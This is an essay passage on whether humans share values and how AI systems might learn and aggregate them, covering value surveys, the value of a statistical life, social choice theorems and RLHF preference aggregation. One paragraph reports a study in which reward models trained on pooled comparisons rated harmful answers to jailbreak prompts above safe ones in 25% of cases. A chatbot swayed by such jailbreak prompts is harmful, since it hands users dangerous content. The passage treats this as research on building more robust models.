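In *Whence Differences in Value Priorities?* (2011), Ronald Fischer and Schwartz compared values across countries using three large surveys, two of which covered more than 60 countries each. They found more agreement than disagreement between countries, and far more variation among individuals within a country than between countries. The main exception was conformity, which looked more like a product of national culture than any other value did.

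A machine that had learned about people in one country would therefore not have to start again in the next, but it could infer little about an individual from their nationality. If differences between countries accounted for a tenth of all variation, knowing someone's country would lower T in the earlier example from 1 to 0.9 and the weight on their own behaviour from 0.2 to 0.18. The machine would start from a slightly better average and misread dissenters almost as badly as before.

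Anthropologists' records provide evidence that doesn't depend on questionnaires. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), Oliver Scott Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse searched ethnographies of 60 societies for moral judgements about seven kinds of cooperation: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources and respecting property. Of the 962 judgements they found, all but one were favourable. The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where stealing openly could earn admiration because it showed that the thief wasn't afraid of anyone. In this case people seem to have valued bravery, which is also on the list, above respect for property.

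The study supports a shared list of moral values, but it doesn't show that societies rank them the same way. A society that puts family before the wider group and one that does the reverse would each count as approving of both. The ethnographic records for some societies also didn't mention all seven values, and such omissions are hard to interpret.

Visitors to the Moral Machine, a website that Edmond Awad and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2018, had to choose between values by deciding whom a self-driving car should spare when its brakes failed. They made about 40 million such decisions, from 233 countries and territories. Worldwide, people generally preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old, but the strength of these preferences varied. The preference for the young was much weaker in a cluster of mostly Asian and Middle Eastern countries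 than in one made up largely of Latin American countries. The visitors had chosen to take part, many were young men, and none faced the consequences of their decisions. Still, the results suggest that people can share values but weigh them differently, like the two drivers who agreed that efficiency came first and then took different roads.

### Evolutionary arguments

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued in *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (2008) that evolution guarantees that people share much of their psychology. A complex mental mechanism, such as an emotion, depends on many genes working together, and sexual reproduction reshuffles genes in every generation. If a mechanism needed six genes and only one person in ten carried each of them, just one person in a million would have all six, so natural selection could hardly favour any of them. Complex mechanisms can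 therefore evolve only if nearly everyone has nearly all of the parts. Individuals can still differ in simpler ways, and the sexes can differ more systematically. The argument comes from the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides.

The argument for common machinery is strong, but common machinery can produce different values. Almost all children are born able to learn a language, yet people speak thousands of different languages. Evolution could also have produced a conditional rule, for instance that people who grow up in danger care more about loyalty to their group. Everyone would then share the rule, but people with different childhoods would have different values. Some of the common machinery, such as the desire for status and the tendency to favour relatives, also divides people.

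The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller objects in his 2022 essay *The heterogeneity of human value types* that AI researchers treat human values as if they were all one kind of thing. Tastes in food, sexual preferences, political loyalties and religious commitments develop in different ways, so a method that learns one kind well may fail with another. Miller has also asked which humans researchers have in mind, given that most people are religious and the researchers mostly are not. He argued in a 2007 paper with Lars Penke and Jaap Denissen that evolution can preserve inherited differences in personality because different temperaments succeed in different circumstances.

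Miller and Yudkowsky disagree less than their titles suggest. Genes with small separate effects can make one person more anxious or sociable than another without altering the underlying design. Yudkowsky's argument makes it likely that people's reward functions share many components, but it doesn't limit T, the term in the pooling formula for variation in how much each component counts. Miller argues that T differs between kinds of value. A learner that used a single T for all of them would be too slow to learn that people dislike pain, or too quick to assume that they share a religion.

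### Davidson's argument from interpretation

The American philosopher Donald Davidson held that we can understand someone only if we broadly agree with them. A visitor among people whose language nobody has translated might hear a woman say something and then see her walk to a well. To know what her words mean, the visitor needs to know what she believes and wants, but the best evidence of that is what she says. Many combinations of beliefs and wants would fit her behaviour. She may want water and believe that the well contains it, or she may want to avoid water and believe that the well is dry.

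Davidson's answer was the principle of charity, which requires the visitor to begin by assuming that the woman is mostly right about obvious things and mostly wants what the visitor would find worth wanting. The visitor can discover disagreements later, but only against this background of agreement. To discover that she considers theft worse than lying, the visitor must first work out which of her words means "theft", and that takes many cases in which the two classify the same acts in the same way. In essays from the 1980s, Davidson applied this reasoning to values as well as beliefs. If it is sound, anyone we can interpret must already share much of what we care about.

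One objection is that people can understand a desire without having it. They can follow the reasoning of a miser, or of a samurai who kills himself to preserve his honour, without being tempted to do the same. In 1973 the philosopher Richard Grandy proposed a weaker principle, under which an interpreter assumes only that other people's beliefs and desires are connected to one another and to the world much as the interpreter's own are. This principle requires people to think in similar ways, such as by sharing standards for recognising mistakes, but it allows their values to be very different.

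A defender of Davidson could reply that honour makes sense as the samurai's motive only because he also cares about his life, his family and his reputation, as other people do. That is plausible, but it supports only the weaker conclusion that he and the interpreter value the same things. It gives no reason to expect him to rank or weigh them as the interpreter would.

The assumptions an interpreter has to make may also be false. Charity works like a strong prior centred on the interpreter's own values. An interpreter who assumes agreement wherever evidence is missing will seem to find agreement whether or not it exists, just as the newcomer in the orchard accepted 13 norms when the others followed five. Davidson allows interpreters to revise their first guesses as evidence comes in, but this helps people the interpreter knows well much more than a stranger it has met once.

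## Valuing one's own body as a test case

An interpreter who assumes that a stranger would rather not be hurt will almost always be right. If people share any preference, it should be this one, so the value people place on their own bodies is the best case for the shared-values hypothesis and a good test of how far it holds.

To avoid getting hurt, people blow on hot soup, hold the rail on icy steps and look before crossing a road. A newborn pulls its foot away from a pinprick. Cultures disagree about which pains are worth bearing, but anthropologists have not found one whose members are indifferent to broken bones. People also expect one another to want to avoid injury. Even Miller, who thinks AI researchers underestimate how much values differ, accepts that most people in most cultures rank murder as worse than assault, and assault as worse than theft.

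The variety of people's self-protective behaviour is better evidence of what they value than the amount of it. A cook may wear gloves out of fear of burns or dislike of grease, but a dislike of grease wouldn't make anyone look both ways before crossing a road. The wish to avoid injury explains all of these habits, while the rival explanations need a new motive for each. If a learner also assumes, as Russell proposes, that people get obvious choices right, it could become nearly certain that people want to stay alive and unhurt.

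That certainty applies only to the preference for not being hurt over being hurt when nothing else is at stake. Something else usually is, as when people drive to the cinema, climb ladders to clean their gutters or take jobs on fishing boats. A machine that drives or advises people has to know how much safety they would give up for time, money or fun.

### The price of a small risk

Economists measure this trade-off with the *value of a statistical life*. Suppose each of 10,000 workers accepts an extra $1,000 for a job that adds 1 in 10,000 to the risk of dying. Together they receive $10 million, and on average one of them dies. The implied figure is therefore $10 million:

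value of a statistical life = payment ÷ added risk = $1,000 ÷ 0.0001 = $10,000,000

None of the workers has agreed to die for $10 million, and most people would refuse any sum for certain death. Pega, Momen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses* that people often mistake this figure for the value of saving a particular person. The figure is a rate of exchange between money and small risks, the kind of weight that inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover.

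Governments use the figure to decide which safety measures are worth paying for. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), in the version effective March 2026, sets it at $14.2 million for 2025. On that basis, a crash barrier expected to prevent one death is worth building if it costs less than $14.2 million. The figure for 2012 was $9.1 million. It has risen by more than half because the department adjusts it for prices and real incomes, not because Americans are thought to value living that much more.

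Official figures also reflect policy, so two recent decisions by US agencies are not evidence that people value their own health differently. The product-safety agency proposed using twice the adult figure for children, and the economist Kip Viscusi objected that there was "no sound rationale" for its approach. The agency dropped the higher figure in February 2026 (Federal Register, 2026). *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution* (Feldscher, 2026) reports that the Environmental Protection Agency will stop counting the economic benefits of better health when it sets pollution limits.

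Published estimates vary widely. Some come from behaviour, such as the higher wages people demand for dangerous work, and others from surveys that ask what people would pay for a little more safety. The OECD's *Mortality Risk Valuation in Policy Assessment* draws on both kinds, using more than 4,000 estimates from 277 studies in 49 countries. *The Value of Statistical Life* (Banzhaf, 2021) combines six earlier meta-analyses, each a statistical summary of many studies. Pega and colleagues produced figures for 182 countries, and *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life* did so for 189. The table gives their results in millions of dollars, though not all in the same year's dollars.

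| Source | Richer countries | Poorer countries |
|---|---|---|
| OECD | 7.1 to 8.5 | About 1 (low- and middle-income) |
| Pega and colleagues | 10.29 | 0.36 (low-income) |
| *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life* | 6.4 | 0.107 (lower-income) |
| Banzhaf | 7.0, with a 90% interval of 2.4 to 11.2 | Not estimated |

Selective publication may considerably inflate some of the high estimates. Researchers are less likely to report a result that is negative or too close to zero to be statistically significant. Doucouliagos, Stanley and Giles (2012), in *Are estimates of the value of a statistical life exaggerated?*, found that correcting for this cut the average from wage studies by 70 to 80%. Surveys don't resolve the question either, because their estimates vary widely. A review in *Measuring the Value of Mortality Risk Reductions in Turkey* lists survey estimates from developing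 countries that range from $4,200 in one Chinese city to $1.32 million in Bangkok.

A machine that took these numbers at face value would conclude that people in rich countries care about staying alive dozens of times as much as people in poor ones. The formula shows why that doesn't follow. Roughly speaking,

value of a statistical life = D ÷ m

where D is how much worse a person considers dying than living, and m is how much one more dollar matters to them. Suppose two people have the same D, 200, and a dollar matters to each in inverse proportion to income. Someone with an income of $50,000 then has a figure of $10 million, and someone with $5,000 has a figure of $1 million. Each would give up 2% of a year's income to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk. The poorer person's number is lower because money is scarcer, and the money might otherwise buy food or medicine, which also protect the body. Robinson,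 Hammitt and O’Keeffe (2019) define the figure as people's willingness to exchange their own income for lower risk, so it was always going to depend on how much income they have.

The example doesn't show that rich and poor people care equally, because I chose the same D for both, and no amount of data on payments can separate D from m. Economists also haven't observed most of the world's poor making these choices. Pega and colleagues found only 17 studies for low- and lower-middle-income countries, so they started from an American figure and assumed that the value of a statistical life falls in proportion to income. When they assumed that it falls faster than income, their estimate for low-income countries dropped from $360,000 to $60,000.

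Comparing people who face the same choice helps. Sierra Leone's international airport lies across an estuary from the capital, and travellers could cross by several kinds of transport that differed in price and danger. In *Risky Transportation Choices and the Value of a Statistical Life*, León and Miguel (2016) used these choices to estimate an average value of a statistical life of $577,000 for African travellers and $924,000 for non-African travellers. The ratio of 1.6 is far below those in the table. African air travellers are probably richer than most of their compatriots, which may be why the gap is smaller.

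Poor information can lower the figure too. Suppose a worker believes that a job adds a risk of 1 in 100,000 and accepts $100 for it. The worker's own rate of exchange is $10 million, but an economist who knows that the real risk is 1 in 10,000 will calculate $1 million. In the 1920s, American women who painted watch dials with radium shaped their brushes with their lips because their employers had told them the paint was harmless, so this behaviour was not evidence of how much they valued their bodies.

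A study of Kenyan families shows how hard it is to separate these explanations, although it concerns the children's bodies rather than the parents' own. In *Spring Cleaning*, Kremer, Leino and colleagues protected some springs from contamination and found that child diarrhoea fell by a quarter. They then estimated how much further families would walk for the cleaner water. The extra walking implied a value of at most $2,715 for each child's death averted, about a third of the figure based on the families' own stated valuations. J-PAL, a research centre that studies poverty, suggests that parents either value their children's health less than planners assume or don't understand the link between water and diarrhoea, though anecdotal evidence suggests they do. Kremer and colleagues consider a third possibility, that people's demand for health rises steeply as they grow richer. A machine that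 measured only the walking could not tell which of these explanations was right.

### People who risk or give up their bodies

Some people knowingly take risks that seem to be evidence against the shared preference. BASE jumpers, for instance, leap from cliffs and buildings with a parachute. In 2007 Kjetil Søreide and colleagues reported nine deaths in 20,850 jumps from one Norwegian mountain, or 1 in 2,317. At the official American value of a statistical life, a risk that size costs about $6,100 a jump. Perhaps the jumper gets more than $6,100 worth of pleasure, cares less than most people about dying, or underestimates the danger.

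The jump fits all three explanations, but what jumpers do beforehand is more informative. They pack their parachutes carefully and call off jumps when the wind is wrong, which someone indifferent to death would have no reason to do. Dangerous sports are therefore mostly a trade-off between safety and excitement. A learner that saw only the jumps would probably misread them.

Living kidney donors accept an operation, weeks of recovery and a slightly higher risk of kidney failure later, for no medical benefit to themselves. The risk of death is small: Allan Massie and colleagues found in 2024 that fewer than 1 in 10,000 recent American donors had died within 90 days. But because American law forbids paying donors, a machine that considered only the donor's body and finances would have to put the donor's value of a statistical life at zero or below. Including the recipient explains the choice,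 because the donor is trading some safety for another person's life. The size of the sacrifice is evidence of how much the recipient matters to the donor.

During Ramadan, Muslims who fast do not eat or drink from dawn to sunset. Islamic law exempts the sick, which suggests that the fast was not meant to express indifference to the body. Many sick people fast anyway. In a 2004 survey of more than 12,000 people with diabetes in 13 countries, Ibrahim Salti and colleagues found that 79% of those with type 2 diabetes fasted for at least 15 days, although dangerous drops in blood sugar were more common during the month. These people are also making a trade-off, accepting a risk that many doctors would advise against in order to fulfil a religious duty.

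Some Jains, usually old or terminally ill, fast until they die, in a practice called *sallekhana*. An Indian high court ruled in 2015 that this was suicide, and the Supreme Court suspended the ruling within weeks. If a person no longer wants to live, the case is a real exception to the core preference. If the person would gladly have lived longer but puts spiritual discipline first, it is a trade-off. The judges had far more evidence than a video of the fast would provide, and they still disagreed about how to treat the practice.

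Refusing life-saving treatment can look equally drastic. Jehovah's Witnesses refuse blood transfusions on religious grounds, but many seek out surgeons who can operate without transfused blood, which shows that they want to live. They still treat the prohibition as absolute, and a reward function that adds up weighted values handles such rules badly, because it predicts that a large enough medical benefit would change a Witness's mind.

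In 1979 an Ontario doctor, David Shulman, treated an unconscious woman, Georgette Malette, after a car accident. She carried a card refusing blood on religious grounds, but he judged that she would die without it and gave her a transfusion. She recovered and sued, and the courts awarded her $20,000. A machine that relied on what nearly everyone wants would also have given her the transfusion, despite the card. People refuse treatment for non-religious reasons too. A patient with advanced cancer who declines another round of chemotherapy may be giving up a few extra weeks of life to feel less sick in the weeks that remain.

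Body integrity dysphoria is harder to reconcile with a shared preference for being uninjured. People with this condition have a lasting wish to be disabled in a particular way, often by losing a healthy limb. For *Desire for Amputation of a Limb* (2005), the psychiatrist Michael First interviewed 52 people who wanted an amputation. None was delusional. Their most common reason was that their anatomy didn't match their sense of who they really were. Of the nine who had already had an arm or leg removed, three had found a surgeon to do it and six had used methods that could have killed them. Those who had lost the limb they wanted to lose told First that they felt better than ever and no longer wanted an amputation.

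First's participants identified themselves as wanting an amputation, so his study can't show how common the wish is or how most people would feel after surgery. But it does show that not everyone wants to keep all their limbs. These people don't see keeping the limb as a benefit that they reluctantly give up for something else. A learner with a strong prior that people value their bodies would tend to treat their requests as errors, just as it would need many observations to infer that a monk didn't want money.

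A defender of a universal preference could reply that these people also want their bodies to be as they should be, and differ from others only about what that means. This saves the generalisation by removing most of its content, since a machine that had learned only that people want their bodies to be right could not determine whether to save the leg.

### Interests that people don't express

In all of these cases, people showed some of what they wanted by speaking or acting. Miller argues that bodies also have interests that people don't express through speech or choice. A body keeps its temperature and blood sugar within narrow limits, repairs wounds and destroys cells that might become cancerous. Most people know little about these processes, and for most of history nobody understood them. In Miller's view, each mechanism still has a goal, in the sense that a thermostat has one, because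 natural selection shaped it to promote survival and reproduction. Miller writes that biological purposes are "not just in the mind of the beholder". A machine that learned only from what people say and do would miss these interests.

His examples have some force. A woman training for a jiu-jitsu competition tells her robot sparring partner to come at her as hard as it can. She doesn't mean it literally, and she couldn't tell the robot how much pressure her elbow will bear. People in a coma can't state a preference or make a choice, yet their bodies still respond to cold and infection, and those responses are some of the best evidence of what would help them.

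The jiu-jitsu example probably doesn't reveal an extra value, though. The woman wants an unbroken elbow, as nearly everyone does, and the robot needs some anatomy, which it could get from a textbook. Likewise, the dial painters wanted to stay healthy but didn't know that radium was harmful. On this reading, Miller has found a real limit to learning from behaviour, since a machine can't learn what is poisoning people without their knowledge just by watching them, but medicine can supply much of the missing knowledge. That also weakens his more pessimistic suggestion that researchers can't align very capable machines with people until biologists understand the body in much finer detail. Doctors have never had that understanding, yet they manage to serve their patients' wish to be well.

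Organ transplants are a problem for the stronger claim that the body's goals count in their own right. A recipient's immune system attacks a donated kidney because natural selection shaped it to attack foreign tissue, and the patient takes drugs for years to stop it. If the immune system's goal counted in its own right, doctors would have to weigh it against the patient's wish for a working kidney, but they don't. Contraception also frustrates the body's reproductive machinery, and most people who use it do so for that reason.

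Miller accepts that a person's wishes should sometimes override the body's. He thinks a machine might put a patient's wishes first when the patient is in severe pain from a terminal illness and has asked doctors to let them die. He also raises the case of a teenager with anorexia who says she shouldn't eat while her body is close to failing, and there the body's goal seems to be the one that should take priority. Many people would agree about both cases. But the two bodies have the same goal, to stay alive, so that goal can't explain why the cases differ. The difference probably lies in whether illness has distorted the person's judgement. To decide that, a machine needs a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe, and biology doesn't provide one.

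### Whose body

The statement that everyone wants their own body to be unharmed can suggest more agreement than it contains. Compare two claims:

- For every person x, x wants x's body to be unharmed.
- For every person x and every person y, x wants y's body to be unharmed.

Nearly everyone values their own body. It doesn't follow that everyone values other people's bodies, and any war shows that this is false. People's preferences have the same form but different objects, since Ann's preference concerns Ann's body and Ben's concerns Ben's.

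Each person wants their own body unharmed. This shared form is enough to predict what people want, but not to satisfy them all. In Kant's example, two monarchs each want Milan, and only one can have it. Wishes about bodies are usually easier to satisfy together, because Ann can avoid being burned without anyone burning Ben. Two soldiers aiming at each other are closer to Kant's case, as are two patients who need the last ventilator.

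Conflict can also arise without anyone intending harm. A heavy car protects the people inside it and endangers the people it hits. In *Pounds That Kill* (2014), Michael Anderson and Maximilian Auffhammer estimated that being struck by a vehicle 1,000 pounds heavier raises the chance of a death in the struck vehicle by 47%. A machine that helped each buyer choose the car safest for its occupants would serve the same preference every time, but could make the roads more dangerous for all of them.

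People also care about other people's bodies, and a machine could learn this by watching parents, nurses and kidney donors. But this is a different preference from valuing one's own body, and it depends much more on who the other person is. Thousands of Americans give a kidney to a relative or friend each year, but only a few hundred give one to a stranger.

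## Conflicting preferences between people

The fourth premise of the shared-values hypothesis is that where people's preferences conflict, a machine can trade them off acceptably or leave the matter alone. Such conflicts can arise even if the machine understands everyone perfectly. If two patients need the last ventilator, for example, it would still have to disappoint one of them.

In his reply to Gardels, Russell briefly describes how the trade-offs might work. A machine would learn a separate preference model for each person on Earth, which he thinks is feasible because Facebook already kept more than two billion individual profiles when he wrote. In the simplest version, the machine would then choose the action that gave the largest sum of everyone's utilities. An action that affected only one country's people, such as China's or America's, would reflect what those people want. If an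 action affected people in both countries and they disagreed, there would have to be trade-offs, whether the United Nations, Microsoft or God made the choice.

Adding up everyone's preferences answers Gardels's complaint that no one conception of the good life suits everybody, because the sum includes everyone's conception. But the same rule for combining preferences applies to everybody, and people disagree about that rule too. If someone thinks that elders should settle a family's disputes, or that no amount of convenience justifies moving a grave, the sum counts that view as one preference among many and follows neither principle.

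Russell suggested in 2015 that machines should do nothing where values conflict, and he gave a decent argument for this in his 2019 slides, *Provably Beneficial AI*. The world as it stands is roughly the result of people acting on their preferences. A fence, for example, is probably where it is because somebody wanted it there. A machine that knows little about people's preferences will therefore usually do better by leaving things as they are.

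The argument is weaker when people disagree about the fence, which may stand there because one neighbour was richer or more stubborn than the other. A machine that did nothing whenever anyone objected would also give a veto to anyone who liked things as they were. If 999 residents wanted it to drain a flooded road and one objected, the road would stay flooded. Doing nothing is reasonable when waiting does little harm and the people involved can settle the matter themselves. But when delay decides the outcome, as it does for the two patients, the machine is still making a choice by doing nothing.

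### What adding up requires

The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for adding utilities in 1955. He assumed that each person has consistent preferences among gambles, and so acts as if maximising average utility. He assumed that the group's preferences are consistent in the same way, and that the group is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are. He proved that the group's utility must then be a weighted sum of its members' utilities:

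group utility = a₁ × u₁ + a₂ × u₂ + …

If the group also prefers whatever all its members prefer, the weights can all be positive.

Harsanyi's theorem excludes some rules that many people find attractive. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) compares an option that gives everyone a utility of 2 with one that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. With equal weights, the sums are the same. Multiplying the utilities would favour the equal option, by 4 to 3 for a group of two, but it requires rejecting one of Harsanyi's assumptions. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond rejected the assumption that the group's preferences are consistent. If Ann and Ben have an equal claim to one kidney, tossing a coin seems fairer than handing it to Ann, but a sum of utilities rates the two procedures the same.

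The other assumptions are demanding too. One is that people have consistent preferences about gambles, which Lichtenstein and Slovic's gamblers did not. Another, as Russell notes in his slides, is that people agree about how likely things are. Suppose Alice is 90% sure it will rain tomorrow, Bob is 90% sure it won't, and a robot can help only one of them. If the robot promises to help Alice if it rains and Bob if it doesn't, each is 90% sure of getting the help. Both prefer this to a coin toss, but no fixed pair of weights would make the robot prefer it. Critch, Desai and Russell showed in 2018 that when people's beliefs differ, the best arrangements shift weight towards those whose predictions turn out to be correct. Everyone would accept such an arrangement beforehand, but people with poor information would gradually lose their influence over the machine.

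Harsanyi's theorem also does not specify how large the weights should be. Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, imagines a woman who comes home hungry and asks her robot for dinner. The robot replies that people in Somalia need help more urgently, and leaves. Nobody would buy this robot, because it gives everyone equal weight. Russell suggests that a robot might owe its owner some loyalty, perhaps related to the price, and that society could compensate owners when it claims the robot's services for others. This would make the robots easier to sell, but would also give more weight to people who can afford one. According to the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Write-up of the Ethics in AI Colloquium*, Russell has also asked whether a machine should serve its designer, its user, everybody or some weighted mixture.

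### Comparing how strongly people want things

Weighting people's utilities is meaningful only if they are all measured in the same unit. Suppose 60% of a town prefers plan X by 1 unit each, and 40% prefers plan Y by 3 units each. Adding these up with equal weights favours plan Y, but the result is valid only if a unit is the same size for everyone.

| Method | Support for X | Support for Y | Result |
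|---|---|---|---|
| Vote | 60% | 40% | X |
| Sum | 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 | 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 | Y |
| Sum, with the second group's scale halved | 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 | 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6 | Tie |

Behaviour doesn't determine the units of a person's rewards, so observing a group can't show whether its reward scale should be halved. Mistakes don't reveal the scale either, because the noisily rational rule depends only on the value of an action multiplied by β, which measures how reliably a person chooses better actions. A person with strong preferences who chooses carelessly can therefore behave exactly like a person with mild preferences who chooses carefully.

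One way round this is to score each person's options from 0 for their worst to 1 for their favourite. If X and Y are the only options, adding up the scores is the same as taking a vote. With more options, the result depends on which others are included. Adding an option that one person dreads moves that person's other scores closer together, so their preferences among those options count for less.

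The economists William Stanley Jevons and Kenneth Arrow doubted that comparing utilities between people meant anything. Russell is much less pessimistic. If two people's brains, faces and behaviour respond to a lollipop in nearly the same way, he finds it odd to insist that one of them might enjoy it a thousand times more than the other. He also suggests using time as a common scale, by asking how many extra minutes each person would wait in an airport departure lounge for the lollipop. Time is more evenly distributed than money, though a five-minute delay matters more to someone who is late for a funeral.

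Russell suspects that people's scales differ, but usually not by very large factors. If he is right, the difficulty arises mostly in close conflicts. In the town, Y has the larger sum unless the machine has overestimated the second group's preferences by a factor of two or more. If those people had preferred Y by 30 units each, the machine could have been wrong by a factor of nearly 20. A machine therefore doesn't need a precise scale to determine that one person's broken leg outweighs another's wait for coffee. Russell's slides list one troublesome exception, the philosopher Robert Nozick's "utility monster", which gets so much more out of everything than anyone else that a machine maximising the sum would give it everything.

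### Voting instead of adding

Voting avoids the problem of scale, because a ranking has no units. But in 1951 Arrow proved that no way of combining rankings of three or more options can meet all of these conditions:

- It works whatever rankings people have.
- It produces a complete and consistent ranking for the group.
- If everyone prefers A to B, so does the group.
- Whether the group prefers A to B depends only on how people rank A against B.
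- No single person's preferences always prevail.

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which 23 voters rank three options. Four rank them ABC, four ACB, nine BCA, four CAB and two CBA. A beats B by 12 votes to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. The majority preferences form a cycle, and three respectable voting methods pick three different winners.

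| Method | How it works here | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | Two points for each first place and one for each second place: C gets 25, B 24 and A 20 | C |
| Instant runoff | C has the fewest first places and drops out, then A beats B | A |
| Ranked pairs | Ignores the narrowest majority, A over B | B |

Arrow's theorem allows all three methods because they violate the fourth condition. For instance, instant runoff picks A when B is a candidate, but if B withdrew, C would beat A under any of the three methods. Conitzer and colleagues, who include Russell, conclude that methods based on rankings generally have to violate this condition to avoid dictators and vetoes.

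There are other ways around Arrow's impossibility theorem. Majority voting works well when there are only two options or when preferences have a suitable pattern. For example, if everyone in a house has an ideal temperature and dislikes other temperatures more the further those are from it, majority preferences never form a cycle, and the middle person's ideal can't lose to any other setting. Adding utilities avoids the theorem by using the strength of preferences as well as their order. But Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that strengths don't help unless they are comparable between people, so this approach still requires a common scale for different people's utilities.

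People may also misreport what they want. Conitzer and colleagues describe three people rating a chatbot's answer from 0 to 10. One of them thinks it deserves a 3 and the others give it a 6, so the average is 5. If the first person gives it a 0 instead, the average falls to 4, which is closer to what they want. This wouldn't work if the machine used the median, which stays at 6. But with three or more options, every reasonable voting method sometimes rewards dishonesty. Russell's machine learns from behaviour, which people can also exaggerate. Someone who knew that the household robot gave priority to whoever was most upset would have a reason to act more upset than they were.

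### What a machine learns from pooled comparisons

Chatbot developers already combine the preferences of people who disagree, often without deliberately choosing how. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a model learns to score answers in a way that predicts their choices, and the developers train the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers. Developers usually train the scoring model as if all the comparisons came from one noisily rational person.

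*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that fitting one set of scores to comparisons from people with different preferences implicitly applies the Borda count. The Borda count ranks answers by how often they win against the other answers, averaged over everybody. The best-fitting scores make each answer's predicted win rate match its actual win rate, and a higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so ranking answers by score gives the same order as ranking them by actual win rate. The proof assumes unlimited data and a model that can give any answer any score.

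Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American subsidy for students from low-income families. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less often, which saves most users a moment's reading but may deprive the others of their chance to go to college. A chatbot that maximised the sum of its users' utilities would have kept the information in.

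The Borda count's winner can also change when an irrelevant option is added. In the town, a learner trained only on error-free choices between X and Y would rate X higher. If Y2, a slightly worse version of Y, is added, the 60% rank the plans X, Y, Y2 and the 40% rank them Y, Y2, X. X then wins 60% of its comparisons, but Y wins 70% because it always beats Y2. Chatbots produce many near-copies of the same answer, so how often an answer appears can affect how highly the learner rates it. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, which requires someone to define "close".

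The result also depends on how carefully people choose. Suppose the townspeople are noisily rational with β = 1. The 60% pick X in 73% of their comparisons with Y, while the 40%, who care more, pick Y in 95% of theirs. X wins only 46% of all comparisons, so the learner ranks Y higher, and Y does have the higher total utility. If β rises to 3, X wins 57% of the time and the learner ranks X higher, although nobody's preferences have changed. The 57% figure would also fit a town where everyone preferred X by about 0.1 units, and in that town X would be the better plan. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that comparisons alone cannot always identify the option with the highest average utility.

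*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how much people can lose as a result. A method's *distortion* is the highest achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method delivers, in the worst case. Choosing X in the town would give a ratio of 1.2 to 0.6, or 2. The paper assumes that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that everyone has the same β. If each person makes only one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least about β ÷ 2. At β = 5, a person choosing between the best and worst possible options picks the better one more than 99% of the time, yet for some populations no method can guarantee more than about 40% of the highest achievable average utility.

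For large β, the distortion of standard RLHF is at least about twice the unavoidable minimum. Developers also usually require the trained chatbot to stay close to the original one, and with that requirement the distortion can grow exponentially with β or have no limit. These are worst cases, and most populations should have less distortion. But the results are optimistic in assuming one scale and one β for everybody, which removes the hardest part of comparing people.

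A method called Nash learning does as well as any method can in this worst case. It looks for a mixture of answers that wins at least half its comparisons, on average, against any other mixture, rather than giving each answer a score. For the 23 voters, it would choose A 27% of the time, B 64% and C 9%. But it always chooses an option that beats every other by a majority, so the 40% would still lose in the two-plan town with β = 3.

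More informative questions could help. One comparison per person can't distinguish a town where nobody cares from one split evenly between passionate opponents, since both produce a 50–50 result. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person can be enough to recover the different types of people in a population, given some assumptions about their preferences. Response times may also reveal how strongly people feel.

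### Keeping disagreement visible

A machine can sometimes avoid combining people's preferences. Conitzer and colleagues point out that a group that can't agree on a restaurant can split up. Russell's separate models would similarly let each personal assistant serve its own user's tastes. But a country can't easily have two tax systems. Separate machines with different goals may also come into conflict, which would move people's disagreement to the machines without resolving it.

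Researchers have tried training several scoring models at once for a chatbot that serves everyone. Halpern and colleagues describe a small set of weighted models that together reproduce the disagreement among users. In the town, a model that scores X higher would have a weight of 60% and one that scores Y higher would have 40%. The chatbot could then present both views, let the user choose, or vary its answers. This approach suits questions that can have different answers for different people, such as those about poetry, better than decisions that need a single answer, such as where to build a bridge.

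A single score tends to hide disagreement, and further training can remove it. Suppose a chatbot starts out equally likely to give either of two answers, and users prefer the first 60% of the time. Gentle training would make it give the first answer 60% of the time. If the developers made the score ten times as influential, it would give that answer about 98% of the time. Halpern and colleagues call this "preference collapse".

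Siththaranjan and colleagues tried to build a scoring model that could detect conflicting preferences. They used comparisons in which some people had judged how helpful answers were and others how harmless. They then tested it on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A standard model trained on the pooled comparisons scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 25% of these prompts. The figure was 13% for a model that estimated a range of scores for each answer and ranked answers by the low end of the range. This model was only slightly worse at identifying helpful answers. The method resembles Russell's advice to hold back where values conflict, and it has a similar drawback, because it gives the most critical judges the most influence. That is desirable when the subject is weapons but not when some users object to harmless information.

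### Preferences for other people's harm

Some people want others to suffer. Russell models this by splitting a person's utility into their own well-being and their concern for someone else's:

Alice's utility = Alice's well-being + c × Bob's well-being

Alice's utility includes Bob's well-being multiplied by a weight, c. If c is positive, Alice cares about Bob. If it is negative, she gains from his misery, which Russell calls negative altruism. If Bob is indifferent to Alice and a machine adds their utilities together, his well-being has a weight of 1 + c in the total. If c is −0.5, his well-being counts half as much as it would if Alice were indifferent to him.

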